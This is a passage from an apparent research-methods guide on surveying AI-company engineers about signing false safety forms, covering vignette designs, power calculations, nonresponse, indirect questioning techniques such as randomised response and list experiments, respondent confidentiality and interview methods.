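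Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario related to oversight, in which a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the five models, like the human respondents, rated the physician more favourably for reporting the fraud. But people did not see the physician who reported it as any more eager to help others, and suspected somewhat more hostility towards colleagues. Every model rated that physician as more eager to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. If a model's answers don't reflect this suspicion, they may understate how hard it is for an engineer to refuse to sign and explain why. Giving the models the ages and student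 status of the human respondents barely changed their ratings.

Prompting a model to play a particular professional has not worked well either. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six people who had worked in security operations centres, where staff watch for cyberattacks, and had six models imitate each of them ten times. The simulated answers rarely matched the real ones. They tended towards moderate positions and generic best practice, while the experts disagreed with one another. The sample was small, but the models also failed to track how practitioners' answers changed in annual industry surveys between 2017 and 2025. In the survey tests, repeated runs of the same model gave nearly identical results, so collecting ten thousand answers would measure the model's behaviour very precisely without adding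 information about engineers.

Newer models might do better than the ones in these studies. To find out, a researcher would have to compare a current model with real staff on the same scenario, which means collecting the answers that the model was supposed to replace. Models are still useful for piloting, because they can flag contradictions in the 26 versions overnight, before the researcher asks any engineer to take part.

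### One version per person

The simplest design gives each respondent a single version of the scenario. Respondents can't see what the researcher is varying, and no earlier version can influence their answers, but the design needs many respondents.

Suppose the researcher wants to compare engineers whom nobody checks with engineers whose forms an outside auditor compares with the logs. To keep the arithmetic simple, count everyone who rates signing as more likely than not as willing to sign. The number of people needed in each group is

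n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares willing to sign in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no difference. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80 percent. If half the unchecked engineers would sign and 35 percent of the audited ones would, this gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group and 334 in total. An analysis that uses the whole rating scale can usually manage with fewer, because it does not throw away the difference between "possibly" and "certainly".

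Suppose the researcher invites 600 safety staff and 17 percent answer, the response rate that Zhang and colleagues got from machine-learning researchers. That leaves 102 people, or 51 per group. The study can then reliably detect only differences of about 26 or 27 percentage points or more, depending on the share who sign in each group. An auditor who cut signing from 50 to 35 percent would be well worth having, but this study would probably miss the effect. To get 334 answers at the same response rate, the researcher would need to invite nearly 2,000 people.

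Testing for joint effects requires even more people. To test whether the auditor's effect changes when the manager asks for a signature, the researcher has to split the sample into four groups and compare one difference with another. Detecting a 15-point change in the auditor's effect requires more than 1,300 people, about four times as many as detecting a 15-point effect.

### Several versions per person

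Most factorial surveys avoid needing so many respondents by giving each person a set of versions, often called a deck, and collecting an answer to each. Kleinewiese, in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, describes needing fewer respondents as the main advantage. The size of the reduction depends on how similar each person's answers are to one another.

Take a reduced form of the engineer's scenario with four versions. Either nobody checks or an outside auditor does, and the manager either leaves the decision to the engineer or asks for a signature. Everything else stays fixed. The regression model is

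Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Aᵢⱼ + β₂Mᵢⱼ + β₃AᵢⱼMᵢⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Yᵢⱼ is the answer of respondent i to version j.
- Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the version has an auditor and 0 if nobody checks.
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the manager asks for a signature and 0 otherwise.
- β₀ is the average answer when nobody checks and the manager leaves the decision to the engineer.
- β₁ is the effect of the auditor in that situation, and β₂ is the effect of the manager's request when nobody checks.
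- β₃ is how much the auditor's effect changes when the manager asks.
- uᵢ is the respondent's general readiness to sign, which raises or lowers all of that person's answers together.
- eᵢⱼ is whatever remains.

The term for each respondent, uᵢ, keeps the analyst from treating four answers by one engineer as if they came from four engineers. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016) say in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* that many studies leave out such parts of the design and so report the wrong margins of error. Dülmer's (2015) model also lets the effect of a feature differ between respondents, which makes sense here because some engineers would never sign, whatever the scenario.

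The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures how similar one person's answers are. It is the variance of uᵢ divided by the combined variance of uᵢ and eᵢⱼ. If ρ is 0, knowing one of an engineer's answers doesn't help predict the others beyond what the versions explain. If ρ is 1, an engineer's answers differ only because of the features of the versions, so a second answer under the same conditions adds no information.

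The *design effect* converts a number of answers into the number of independent answers they are worth:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions each person answers. Suppose 102 staff answer four versions each and ρ is 0.5 (an invented value, which a pilot would have to estimate). They give 408 answers, but the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so these are worth only about 163 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference falls from about 26 points to about 21.

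This formula applies when each person sees the same oversight in all four versions and only other features change. If half of a person's versions have an auditor and half don't, the researcher can compare each engineer's answers with and without one. Each engineer's general readiness to sign then cancels out, and the design effect becomes 1 − ρ, or 0.5 in this example. The 408 answers give as much precision as 816 independent ones, and the study can detect a difference of about 10 points.

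The number of people needed to tell 50 from 35 percent shows how large the saving is (again with ρ = 0.5):

| Versions per person | People needed if each sees one oversight condition | People needed if each sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | – |
| 2 | 251 | 84 |
| 4 | 209 | 42 |
| 8 | 188 | 21 |

If each person sees only one oversight condition, extra versions soon stop helping. Even a hundred versions per person would not bring the number of people needed below 167, because the study would still be comparing different people. The small numbers in the last column depend on the auditor changing everyone's answer by roughly the same amount. If the auditor changes only some engineers' answers, as is likely, the study needs more people. In any case, 21 engineers would represent the profession poorly.

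### What respondents notice

Engineers who read that nobody checks the forms, and a minute later that an auditor does, will realise that the study is about auditors. Some will then give the answer they think an auditor's presence should lead to. This can make auditors look more effective than they would if each engineer saw only one version.

Steiner and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied whether Austrians think that men and women should earn the same for the same job. Few people would openly propose paying women less, so the researchers showed each respondent only men or only women and varied other features, such as education and experience, within the deck. This design needed a larger sample. With nine descriptions per person, they calculated that they would need 1,300 respondents to detect a 3 percent pay gap with 80 percent power. They could afford 1,000, enough to detect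 a gap of about 4 percent. To compensate, they asked respondents to judge fair pay in relation to their own job and income, which made the answers less erratic, and they balanced the decks across age, sex and interviewer.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a study of how using AI at work affects people's willingness to ask colleagues for help, took the opposite approach and had each participant rate a deck drawn from 36 versions, with icons and highlighting to make the differences easier to see. This helps respondents notice every feature but makes the study's purpose more obvious. That may be acceptable in a study about asking for help, but it is riskier in one about signing a false safety form.

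For the engineer's scenario, it seems best to vary the manager within each deck and keep the checker the same. If there are too few staff for that, the researcher can vary both in random order and analyse everyone's first answer separately. People give their first answer before they have seen any contrast between versions. If the checker had a much larger effect in the full data than in the first answers, that would suggest respondents had guessed the study's purpose. With 102 staff this comparison is crude, because the first answers alone are no better than a study in which each person sees only one version.

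Order can affect the answers in other ways. An engineer who has just read about an audit may still be thinking about it when the next version says that nobody checks, which would make the two conditions look more alike. Someone who rates the first version as "certain to sign" cannot give a higher rating if the next one is more tempting. *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments* (Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz, 2020) tested a possible remedy with students who rated 20 versions each, showing them the extreme cases first so that they knew the range. For a sensitive topic, this reveals too much. Randomising the order separately for each person is safer because it spreads these influences evenly across the conditions, and the model can include a term for the position of each version.

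### Choosing a subset of versions

Nobody will read all 26 versions of the full scenario, so the researcher has to choose which ones each person gets. The traditional method is to draw them at random, which is easy and works on average. But one person's set may happen to pair auditors mostly with managers who want a signature, which partly mixes together, or *confounds*, the effects of the two features. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* contrasts random draws with systematic designs, in which the researcher decides in advance which effects to confound.

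Steiner and colleagues used a systematic design to divide 162 descriptions, 81 of men and 81 of women, into decks of nine, with nine decks for each sex. The design let them estimate the effect of each feature, and the joint effect of each pair of features, separately from differences between decks. Only some joint effects of three or more features could not be separated from those differences, and the researchers considered these rarely important.

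A similar division works for the engineer's 24 checked versions. The two frequencies, two consequences and two managers make eight combinations, which form four pairs of opposites that differ in all three features, such as "one in twenty, no action, leaves the decision to you" and "one in two, off release work, asks you to sign". Each deck uses a different pair for each of the three checkers, making six versions, and four decks cover all 24. Every deck shows each checker twice and each setting of the other features three times. If the researcher adds the two unchecked versions to every deck, a quarter of the answers concern unchecked engineers.

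The drawback is that some joint effects, such as that of frequency and consequence, are partly confounded with differences between decks. Every respondent also sees all three checkers. To hide the fact that the checker varies, a researcher would have to build each deck around a single checker and give the unchecked versions to a separate group.

Balancing the decks by hand gets hard when there are more features or when features have unequal numbers of settings. Software can search for a *D-efficient* design, a selection of versions that lets the researcher estimate all the chosen effects together as precisely as possible. The researcher has to specify in advance which joint effects matter. If they leave out the joint effect of the auditor and the manager, the program may pick versions that can't be used to estimate it.

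### People who do not answer

All these calculations treat the 102 staff who answered as a random sample of the 600, which they probably are not. The scenario describes an engineer with a release due the next day, and engineers in that position have the least time for a survey. Staff who have signed a false form may prefer not to discuss it, and colleagues who are angry about such forms may be eager to.

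Suppose 20 percent of those who answer would sign, but 40 percent of those who don't would. The true share among all 600 is then 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 40, or about 37 percent, so the survey's estimate is 17 points too low. Inviting 6,000 people would not help if the same kinds of people answered, because it would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Without any assumption about the 498 who didn't answer, we can say only that the true share is between 3 percent (if none of them would sign) and 86 percent (if all would).

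Estimates of effects are safer than estimates of levels when some people don't answer, but they can still be biased. Random assignment keeps the comparison between conditions fair among those who answer, but the effect may be different among those who don't. For example, about a fifth of the staff might answer, most of them scrupulous people. If the auditor lowers signing by 5 points among them and by 20 points among the rest, the survey estimate is 5 points, while the effect on the whole staff is about 17.

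People who drop out after reading the scenario do more damage, because they can undo the random assignment. Suppose 60 engineers read the unchecked version and 30 of them would sign, but ten of those 30 find the question too incriminating and close the survey. The researcher then sees 20 signers among 50 people, or 40 percent instead of 50. If nobody drops out of the audited group, where 35 percent would sign, the measured effect of auditing shrinks from 15 points to 5. The survey software should therefore record which version each person received as soon as it appears, so the researcher can report how many people dropped out of each group.

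Before sending the invitations, the researcher should also plan how to learn about the people who do not reply. If the company supplies figures on its staff by team and seniority, the researcher can see which groups are underrepresented. Comparing early answers with those that came only after two reminders may hint at what the nonrespondents would have said, although people who reply reluctantly may differ from those who never reply. A better use of a limited budget is to pick 50 of the 498 nonrespondents at random and phone them with a two-minute version of the survey. If 30 answer, they may reveal more about the missing staff than another hundred volunteers would.

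## Getting truthful answers to sensitive questions

An engineer who agrees to take part may still lie. Others may truthfully answer a slightly different question from the one the researcher meant, so the researcher has to choose the question's format before worrying about honesty.

### Yes or no, or a number

The engineer's scenario ends with "How likely would you be to sign the form today?", which respondents can answer with a number from 0 to 100. A yes-or-no question is easier to answer and to compare with a real form, which is either signed or not. But it can hide differences in how likely people are to sign. Suppose ten engineers each have a 30 percent chance of signing on a given day. All ten could truthfully answer "no", and the survey would show that nobody signs, although on a typical day three of them would. If an auditor cut each engineer's chance of signing to 10 percent, the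 survey would show no effect.

Suppose ten engineers each have a 30 percent chance of signing. If the researcher asks them for that chance as a number, all ten answer 30, and the average is the share we should expect to sign. Admitting to a 30 percent chance is also easier than saying "yes". But the average depends on how well people judge their own chances, and they may use the scale differently. One engineer might write 50 to mean "I have no idea", and another might write 0 to mean "that would be wrong". The researcher should publish the full distribution of answers, since an average of 30 could also come from three engineers who are certain to sign and seven who never would.

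### "Would you" and "should you"

The best evidence on "should" and "would" wordings comes from *situational judgement tests*, which employers and universities use to select people. The test describes a problem at work and lists possible responses. Some versions ask which response is best ("should"), and others ask which the applicant would most likely choose ("would").

People seem to treat "What would you do?" and "What should you do?" as the same question when they have something to lose. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) randomly assigned 2,184 medical college applicants to one wording or the other and found no meaningful difference in average scores. *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance* (2021) gave a test with both wordings to 946 medical residents, who had little at stake, and to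 275 residency applicants. "Would" scores were lower than "should" scores, and the gap was wider among the residents, presumably because they felt freer to admit that they don't always do what they should.

In *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel asked 203 people to take a test twice, once honestly and once trying to look good. Faking raised scores on what people said they would do by 0.34 standard deviations among those who answered honestly first, and by 0.15 among those who faked first.

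The wording seems to matter little for selecting applicants. The 2009 study found that both versions predicted later performance equally well, and a 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. This is less reassuring for a study of oversight, because a test can rank applicants correctly even if they all exaggerate their virtue by the same amount, and their scores would then overstate how well they would behave.

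An engineer who suspects that their employer will see the answers has much the same incentive as a job applicant to give answers that look good. It is worth asking respondents what they would do before asking what they should do. If almost everyone gives the same answer to both questions, they may be unusually principled, or they may have answered the first question with what they think they should do.

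### "You" and "a typical colleague"

Researchers can also ask what a colleague would do, which respondents can answer without shame. "Would a typical colleague sign?" is a poor question because the correct answer is "no" even if 30 of 100 colleagues would sign. Asking "Out of 100 engineers in this position, how many would sign?" avoids this problem.

Asking engineers what other engineers would do measures their beliefs about other people. Engineers rarely see each other's forms, so they may rely on one notorious case or assume that everyone is like them. Someone who has signed a false form has a motive to believe that everybody does it. Questions about real colleagues also risk double counting. If one engineer in a team of ten signs a false form and the other nine hear about it, 90 percent of the team can truthfully report knowing someone who did. Only a comparison with actual conduct can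 show whether people predict others better than themselves.

### When people have a reason to lie

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only if the respondent

- has some person or organisation in mind,
- thinks that this person or organisation could work out the answer,
- believes that it prefers a particular answer, and
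- expects to pay a price for giving a different one.

All four conditions are likely to hold for an engineer whose employer might see the survey. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with an indirect technique across 30 years of studies, mostly on political subjects, and found that distortion in the direct answers was typically below 10 percentage points. Few of those respondents could have lost their jobs over an answer, so the distortion may well be larger among AI staff.

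*Pouring water into wine* lists the usual advice, which includes neutral wording, anonymity and a survey without an interviewer. These measures help only partly. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, describe a study that checked university alumni's answers about poor grades against the university's records. False denials were most common in telephone interviews but remained common online.

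Three techniques hide each person's answer even from the researcher. For example, suppose 400 developers consider the statement "In the past year, I signed a safety form for a test that nobody had run", and it is true of 20 percent of them.

### Randomised response

In *randomised response*, which Warner introduced in 1965, chance determines some respondents' answers. In one common version, each developer tosses a coin in private, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" doesn't expose anyone, because the coin toss may have required it.

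About 200 developers get heads and say "yes". Of the 200 who get tails, 40 (20 percent) also say "yes", which makes 240 in all, or 60 percent. The researcher sees only this total and works backwards. If π is the true share and λ the share of "yes" answers, then

λ = ½ + ½π, and therefore π = 2λ − 1

With λ = 0.6, this gives π = 0.2, the correct answer. But the researcher has to double λ, which also doubles its random error and so quadruples its variance:

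variance of the estimate = 4λ(1 − λ)/n = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4/400 = 0.0024

If 400 developers answered a direct question truthfully, the estimate would have a variance of π(1 − π)/n = 0.2 × 0.8/400 = 0.0004. The coin makes the variance six times larger, so it takes 2,400 developers to match that precision.

Höglinger and Jann give a general formula that also covers dice and other devices. Let p₁ be the chance that someone who signed a false form says "yes", and p₀ the chance that someone who didn't says "yes". Then

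π = (λ − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀), with variance λ(1 − λ)/[n(p₁ − p₀)²]

For the coin, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is ½. The closer together these two probabilities are, the less an answer reveals about the person, but the larger the variance of the estimate.

The method also requires innocent people to say "yes" to an accusation when a coin lands on heads, and some will refuse. If one developer in ten says "no" regardless of the coin, the share of "yes" answers falls from 60 to 54 percent and the estimate drops from 20 to 8 percent.

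### The list experiment

In a *list experiment*, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them. A computer randomly divides the 400 developers into two groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I worked on a weekend before a release" and "I changed teams". The second reads the same four plus the one about the false form. If the first group counts 1.9 true statements on average and the second counts 2.1, the difference must come from the added statement:

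estimated share = 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2, or 20 percent

Respondents don't have to admit to the sensitive statement directly or toss a coin. But a developer in the second group who answers "five" has admitted that every statement is true, including the sensitive one, so the list should include some statements that are true of most people and some that are true of very few. Choosing statements that are rarely true of the same person also helps, because the counts then vary less.

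The main drawback of a list experiment is imprecision. Half the sample never sees the sensitive statement, and the harmless ones add noise to everyone's count. Blair and colleagues calculate that for conduct found in half the population, the variance is about 14 times that of a direct question. With their typical values and a true share of 20 percent, it is about 20 times. A *double list* roughly halves the variance. Everyone sees two lists, and each half of the sample sees the sensitive statement in a different one, so each group serves as the comparison for the other.

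### The crosswise model

The *crosswise model* pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one that is true for a known share of people, such as "My mother was born in January or February". Respondents answer "same" if both statements are true or both are false, and "different" if exactly one is true. Neither answer is incriminating, which should remove the temptation to deny the sensitive statement to be safe.

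Suppose that one mother in six was born in those months. Among the 80 developers who signed a false form, about 13 answer "same" because the birthday statement is also true. Among the 320 who did not, about 267 answer "same" because both statements are false. That makes 280, or 70 percent. In the general formula, λ is now the share who answer "same", p₁ is ⅙ and p₀ is ⅚, so

π = (0.70 − 0.83)/(0.17 − 0.83) = 0.2

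The variance is about three times that of a direct question. The next table shows the margins of error (95 percent) for all the methods when the true share is 20 percent and everyone follows the instructions:

| Method | 400 developers | 102 safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±4 points | ±8 points |
| Crosswise model | ±7 points | ±13 points |
| Randomised response (coin) | ±10 points | ±19 points |
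| List experiment (single list) | ±18 points | ±35 points |

For 102 safety staff, the single list experiment is practically useless. It would come closer to the truth on average only if a direct question were off by more than about 18 percentage points. If the true share were 20 percent, almost every guilty person would have to deny it to produce an error that large. Measuring the effect of an auditor this way is even harder because it requires comparing two groups. Blair and colleagues show that even with 2,000 respondents, the groups must differ by more than 20 points for a list experiment to have 80 percent power to detect the difference.

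### What happened when researchers checked the answers

For years, researchers judged these techniques by whether they produced more confessions than a direct question. This "more is better" rule assumes that nobody confesses to something they haven't done. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested that assumption by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost none of them could have experienced. When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received a donated organ, and 2 of 547 said they had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model produced estimates of 8 and 5 percent.

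Careless answers could produce errors of this size. Schnapp points out in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* that someone who picks "same" or "different" at random pushes the estimate towards 50 percent. If the true share is zero, the estimate will be 8 percent when only 16 percent of respondents answer at random. Höglinger and Diekmann looked for the cause in their own data but could not attribute it to any single factor.

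Höglinger and Jann ran a stricter test that compared answers about cheating with actual cheating. More than 6,000 workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk played a dice game for a $2 bonus. Some predicted the roll privately and then reported whether they had been right. Since only one in six should have been right, the researchers calculated that about 25 percent had cheated. When asked directly afterwards, only 10 percent of the cheaters admitted it. Two forms of randomised response did little or no better.

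The crosswise model got almost 30 percent of cheaters to admit cheating, but it also counted about 11 percent of honest players as cheaters. Because there were three honest players for every cheater, about half of the apparent confessions came from honest players. Errors like these also hide the effects of oversight. If the cheating rate were 15 percentage points higher in one group than in another, the crosswise estimates would differ by only about 3 points.

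The most encouraging result for randomised response comes from a telephone survey about a 2011 referendum in Mississippi on declaring that life begins at conception. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, surveyed people who had voted in 19 counties where 65 percent of voters had rejected the measure. When asked directly, only about 30 percent of respondents said they had voted against it. In the county-level estimates, weighted to correct for nonresponse, the direct question was off by 24 percentage points on average, the list experiment by 15 and randomised response by 4.

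That large improvement may be partly luck. Among respondents who later reported their practice coin toss, 65 percent said it had landed on heads, so some of them had probably lied or never tossed a coin. The official results are also county totals, in which false confessions can cancel out false denials. Höglinger and Jann's test could distinguish the two kinds of error, so it is the better guide to whether individuals answer truthfully.

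A recent survey on AI use suggests that hiding each person's answer from the researchers may not be enough to get truthful answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 workers on Prolific whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. About 11 percent said yes when asked directly, and a double list experiment gave an estimate of 14 percent, a difference that chance could explain. They also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68 percent had used it on a study at least once.

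About 63 percent of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43 percent of the whole sample had used AI on a study, which is three times the list estimate. The comparison is rough because the 408 had submitted more than 1,700 studies each on average, giving them many opportunities to use AI. Respondents may also have forgotten asking a chatbot a single question or thought it too trivial to count, and no technique for hiding answers can correct that.

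Researchers have tried to repair the crosswise model. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity* found that fuller instructions reduced false positives only among well-educated respondents, which is promising for surveys of engineers. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) adds an anchor question, whose true answer the researcher knows, to estimate how many people are answering carelessly. Suppose the anchor shows that 10 percent of people answer carelessly, and the uncorrected estimate for false forms is 23 percent. Random answers contribute 5 of those points (half of 10), so the corrected share is (23 − 5)/0.9, or 20 percent. This correction works only if people are as careless with the anchor as with the real question.

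A direct question is the better choice for surveying a hundred or so safety staff, provided they trust the survey. With several thousand developers, the crosswise model is worth trying on part of the sample, as long as the survey includes a statement that should be true of no one.

### Pledges and consequences

Another approach is to ask respondents to promise to be honest. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also found a small benefit across several studies, about 20 percent lower odds of dishonesty, although in one study the oath made people less honest.

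An oath's effect on lying depends on the type of lie. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, lies that helped the liar but hurt someone else had a starting rate of 33 percent, and an oath cut them by 70 percent. Lies that benefited both sides were much more common (79 percent), and the oath had no significant effect on them. An engineer who denies having signed a false form may see the denial as the second kind of lie, because it protects the team and seems to hurt nobody.

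These experiments measured honesty in games, where the researcher knew or could calculate the truth. In a scenario study, a pledge could backfire by reminding engineers of honesty just before the researcher asks whether they would sign a false statement. If fewer of them then say they would sign, the researcher can't tell whether they have become more truthful about themselves or more eager to look honest. A pledge should therefore mention only the survey ("I will report what I would really do"), and the researcher should assign it at random to measure its effect.

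Telling respondents that the results will have consequences is riskier. Economists sometimes do this when they ask what people would pay for a public good, hoping people will think harder if their answers could affect a decision. But engineers who believe that a regulator will use the survey to decide on audits have a reason to answer strategically. Those who dislike audits can claim that everyone already behaves well, and those who want them can exaggerate the misconduct. The results from the medical applicants also suggest that higher stakes make people describe what they should do rather than what they would do. It is safer to tell respondents truthfully who will read the results, without suggesting that particular answers will lead to particular rules.

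### Protecting staff who answer

Engineers have the most reason to answer truthfully when their answers can't hurt them. At AI companies, a sentence about confidentiality isn't enough to give them that assurance, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over suspected leaks.

The first protection is to deny the employer access to the data. An outside team should run the survey on its own servers and refuse in writing to share individual answers, even if the company pays for the study or supplies the staff list. Respondents should use their own phones or computers, because a company can monitor its laptops and network. The survey software should not store internet addresses, exact times or links unique to each respondent. Open questions also need care, because an engineer who describes an unusual test may be identifiable as the only person who worked on it.

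People should also be free to skip any question. Skipping makes the results less certain, but the researcher can report the lowest and highest shares possible given the missing answers, as with staff who never reply. Requiring an answer would hide that uncertainty and might make people quit the survey.

Published tables can expose people too. If a report shows that 40 percent of the five engineers on a biological testing team signed a false form, their manager knows that two of them did. A common safeguard is to publish no results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people. But a reader can sometimes work out a hidden group's results by subtraction, for example if the report gives results for all 102 staff and for the 97 outside that team. A minimum size also fails if everyone in a group gives the same answer. If the report shows that all twelve members of a team signed, it reveals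 what each of them did.

The law may limit what a researcher can promise respondents. A court can order researchers to hand over records, and a promise of confidentiality does not necessarily override the order. Staff may also have signed agreements that forbid them to describe internal tests, and some researchers may have a duty to report certain dangers. Researchers should get legal advice before collecting anything, explain these limits plainly to respondents, avoid recording identifying details where possible, and delete any they do record as early as they can. Scenarios have an advantage over direct questions here, because saying what one would do in an invented company is not a confession and reveals no company secrets.

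### Checking employment without learning names

Anonymity makes it hard to know whether respondents work where they say they do. If anyone with the link can answer, a former employee with a grudge could respond several times, and so could a manager who wants the company to look good. The obvious check is to send a message to each respondent's work address, but then the researcher learns who the respondents are, and the employer may learn who took part.

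One solution is to split the work between two organisations. The first checks a person's employment, perhaps by looking at a staff badge on a video call, and hands out a random code without recording who received which one. The second runs the survey and accepts each code once. The first organisation therefore doesn't see the answers, and the second doesn't know who gave them.

The two organisations could still identify respondents by comparing their records. If only one person received a code at three o'clock on Tuesday and an answer arrives at five past three, it is easy to guess who sent it. The first organisation should therefore hand out codes in large batches, and the second should wait several days before opening the survey. Some engineers will still refuse to show a badge to a stranger, and those with the most to hide may be the most likely to refuse. A researcher could give part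 of the sample an open link with no badge check and compare the answers, although a difference might come from impostors or from greater candour.

Full anonymity also rules out the best kind of matched validation, because the researcher can't connect an engineer's answer with the forms that engineer later signs. The researcher can only compare the share of a company's staff who say they would sign with the share of its forms that turn out to be false. As in Mississippi, these totals could agree even if many individual answers were wrong.

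## Asking AI staff directly

A scenario can contain only what its writer has thought of. Engineers who sign release forms know which checks everybody ignores, whose permission they need to skip a test and what happened to the last person who refused. Researchers can learn these things by asking them directly, through an anonymous survey, a semi-structured interview or a critical-incident interview, which reconstructs one real event.

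### Surveys, interviews and reconstructed events

An *anonymous survey* is the best of these for finding out how common something is. The researcher has to decide which group the percentage describes. Suppose 100 staff answer, 40 of them signed a release form in the past year, and 8 of those signed for a test that nobody had run. That is 8 percent of respondents, but 20 percent of those who had the opportunity. The survey should ask how many forms each person signed, how many of those covered an unfinished test, and who, if anyone, was going to check them. Without the last question, the researcher can't connect the answers to oversight.

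Readers of other people's surveys also need to know which group a percentage covers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which 82 percent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputation. If that means 82 percent of all AI workers, the figure would be remarkable, because at least that many must have had a concern. It would be less surprising if it covered only workers who had one.

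In a *semi-structured interview*, the researcher brings a list of topics but can change the order and follow up on unexpected answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, followed the usual steps to study how software practitioners decide whether to let an AI agent run a command or change a file. They tested their questions on two people and then interviewed 18 practitioners, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes each. They labelled transcript passages with short descriptions called codes, compared one another's coding, and grouped the codes into themes. Few new codes appeared after the twelfth interview and none in the last two, so they stopped recruiting.

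Researchers stop interviewing at *saturation*, the point where more interviews with similar people would probably add little. But they can reach saturation without hearing about any disasters if everyone who has approved a disastrous command declines to take part.

The *critical-incident interview* goes back to the psychologist John Flanagan, who described the technique in 1954 after work with the US Army Air Forces. The interviewer concentrates on one event and asks for facts before opinions. For the engineer's form, the interview could go like this:

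1. Choose the event by a rule, such as "the most recent release for which a required test was late". If engineers choose freely, they will tell their best story.
2. Build a timeline. When did the engineer learn that the test was late, whom did they tell, and when did they sign or refuse?
3. Go back over each decision. What did the engineer know at that moment, what else could they have done, and who could have found out?
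4. Change one fact. "Suppose an outside auditor had been due the following week. What would you have done?"

The last step turns the event into a scenario whose background the engineer has supplied. Gary Klein and colleagues used such "what if" questions when they adapted the technique to study how fire commanders make decisions.

The method relies on memory, so an engineer who knows that the release went well may remember the decision to sign as more careful than it was. Checking a calendar or notes helps people recall dates more than motives. The interviews are also slow. Twenty hours might produce twenty events, which is plenty for learning how false forms come about but far too few for estimating how often they do.

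Researchers can reconstruct some events without interviewing anyone. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and records dozens of features of each. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports AI insiders with safety concerns, has done something similar for six named whistleblowers in AI and technology. Both collections start with people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others in the same position kept quiet. An interviewer who asks every engineer about the most recent late test will hear from people who spoke up and people who didn't.

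### What people did and what they would do

The first three steps of that interview are about what the engineer did, and the last is about what the engineer would do. Employers choose between the same two kinds of question in job interviews. Taylor and Small (2002) compared them in *Asking Applicants What They Would Do Versus What They Did Do*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of many studies that correlated the scores people got for their interview answers with their job performance.

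Questions about past behaviour and questions about hypothetical situations both predicted job performance, but those about past behaviour did better. Where interviewers scored the answers against written examples of good and bad ones, the average correlation with job performance was 0.63 for past behaviour and 0.47 for hypothetical situations. Squaring these correlations shows that the interview scores account for about 40 percent and 22 percent of the variation in job performance, respectively. The correlations are corrected for imperfect measurement, so the raw ones were lower.

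This is a good reason to ask engineers about past conduct whenever they have some to report, but it is weaker evidence about oversight than it may look. Most of the comparison is between different studies, so differences in the jobs or employers may explain part of the gap. As with situational judgement tests, a high correlation shows only that the interviews ranked people well, not that the answers gave the right level. "Job performance" usually means a supervisor's rating of someone's work as a whole, while a study of oversight is about one choice that the supervisor might never hear about.

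For an oversight condition that nobody has experienced, such as an embedded evaluator, the researcher still has to ask a hypothetical question.

### What machine-learning researchers said in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked such a question in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey.

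Each respondent gave an opinion on two of three kinds of project, which a computer chose at random. The projects were lethal autonomous weapons, which find and fire on targets by themselves, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and logistics software for the military. Respondents who opposed a project then had to suppose that their own organisation had decided to work on it. They could choose any number of actions from a list that ran from "nothing" to "resign or threaten to resign from your job". The results for resigning were:

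| Project | People asked about the project | Opponents who got the follow-up question | Would resign or threaten to, among those opponents | Would resign or threaten to, among all asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 306 | 225 | 42% | 31% |
| Surveillance | 289 | 115 | 27% | 11% |
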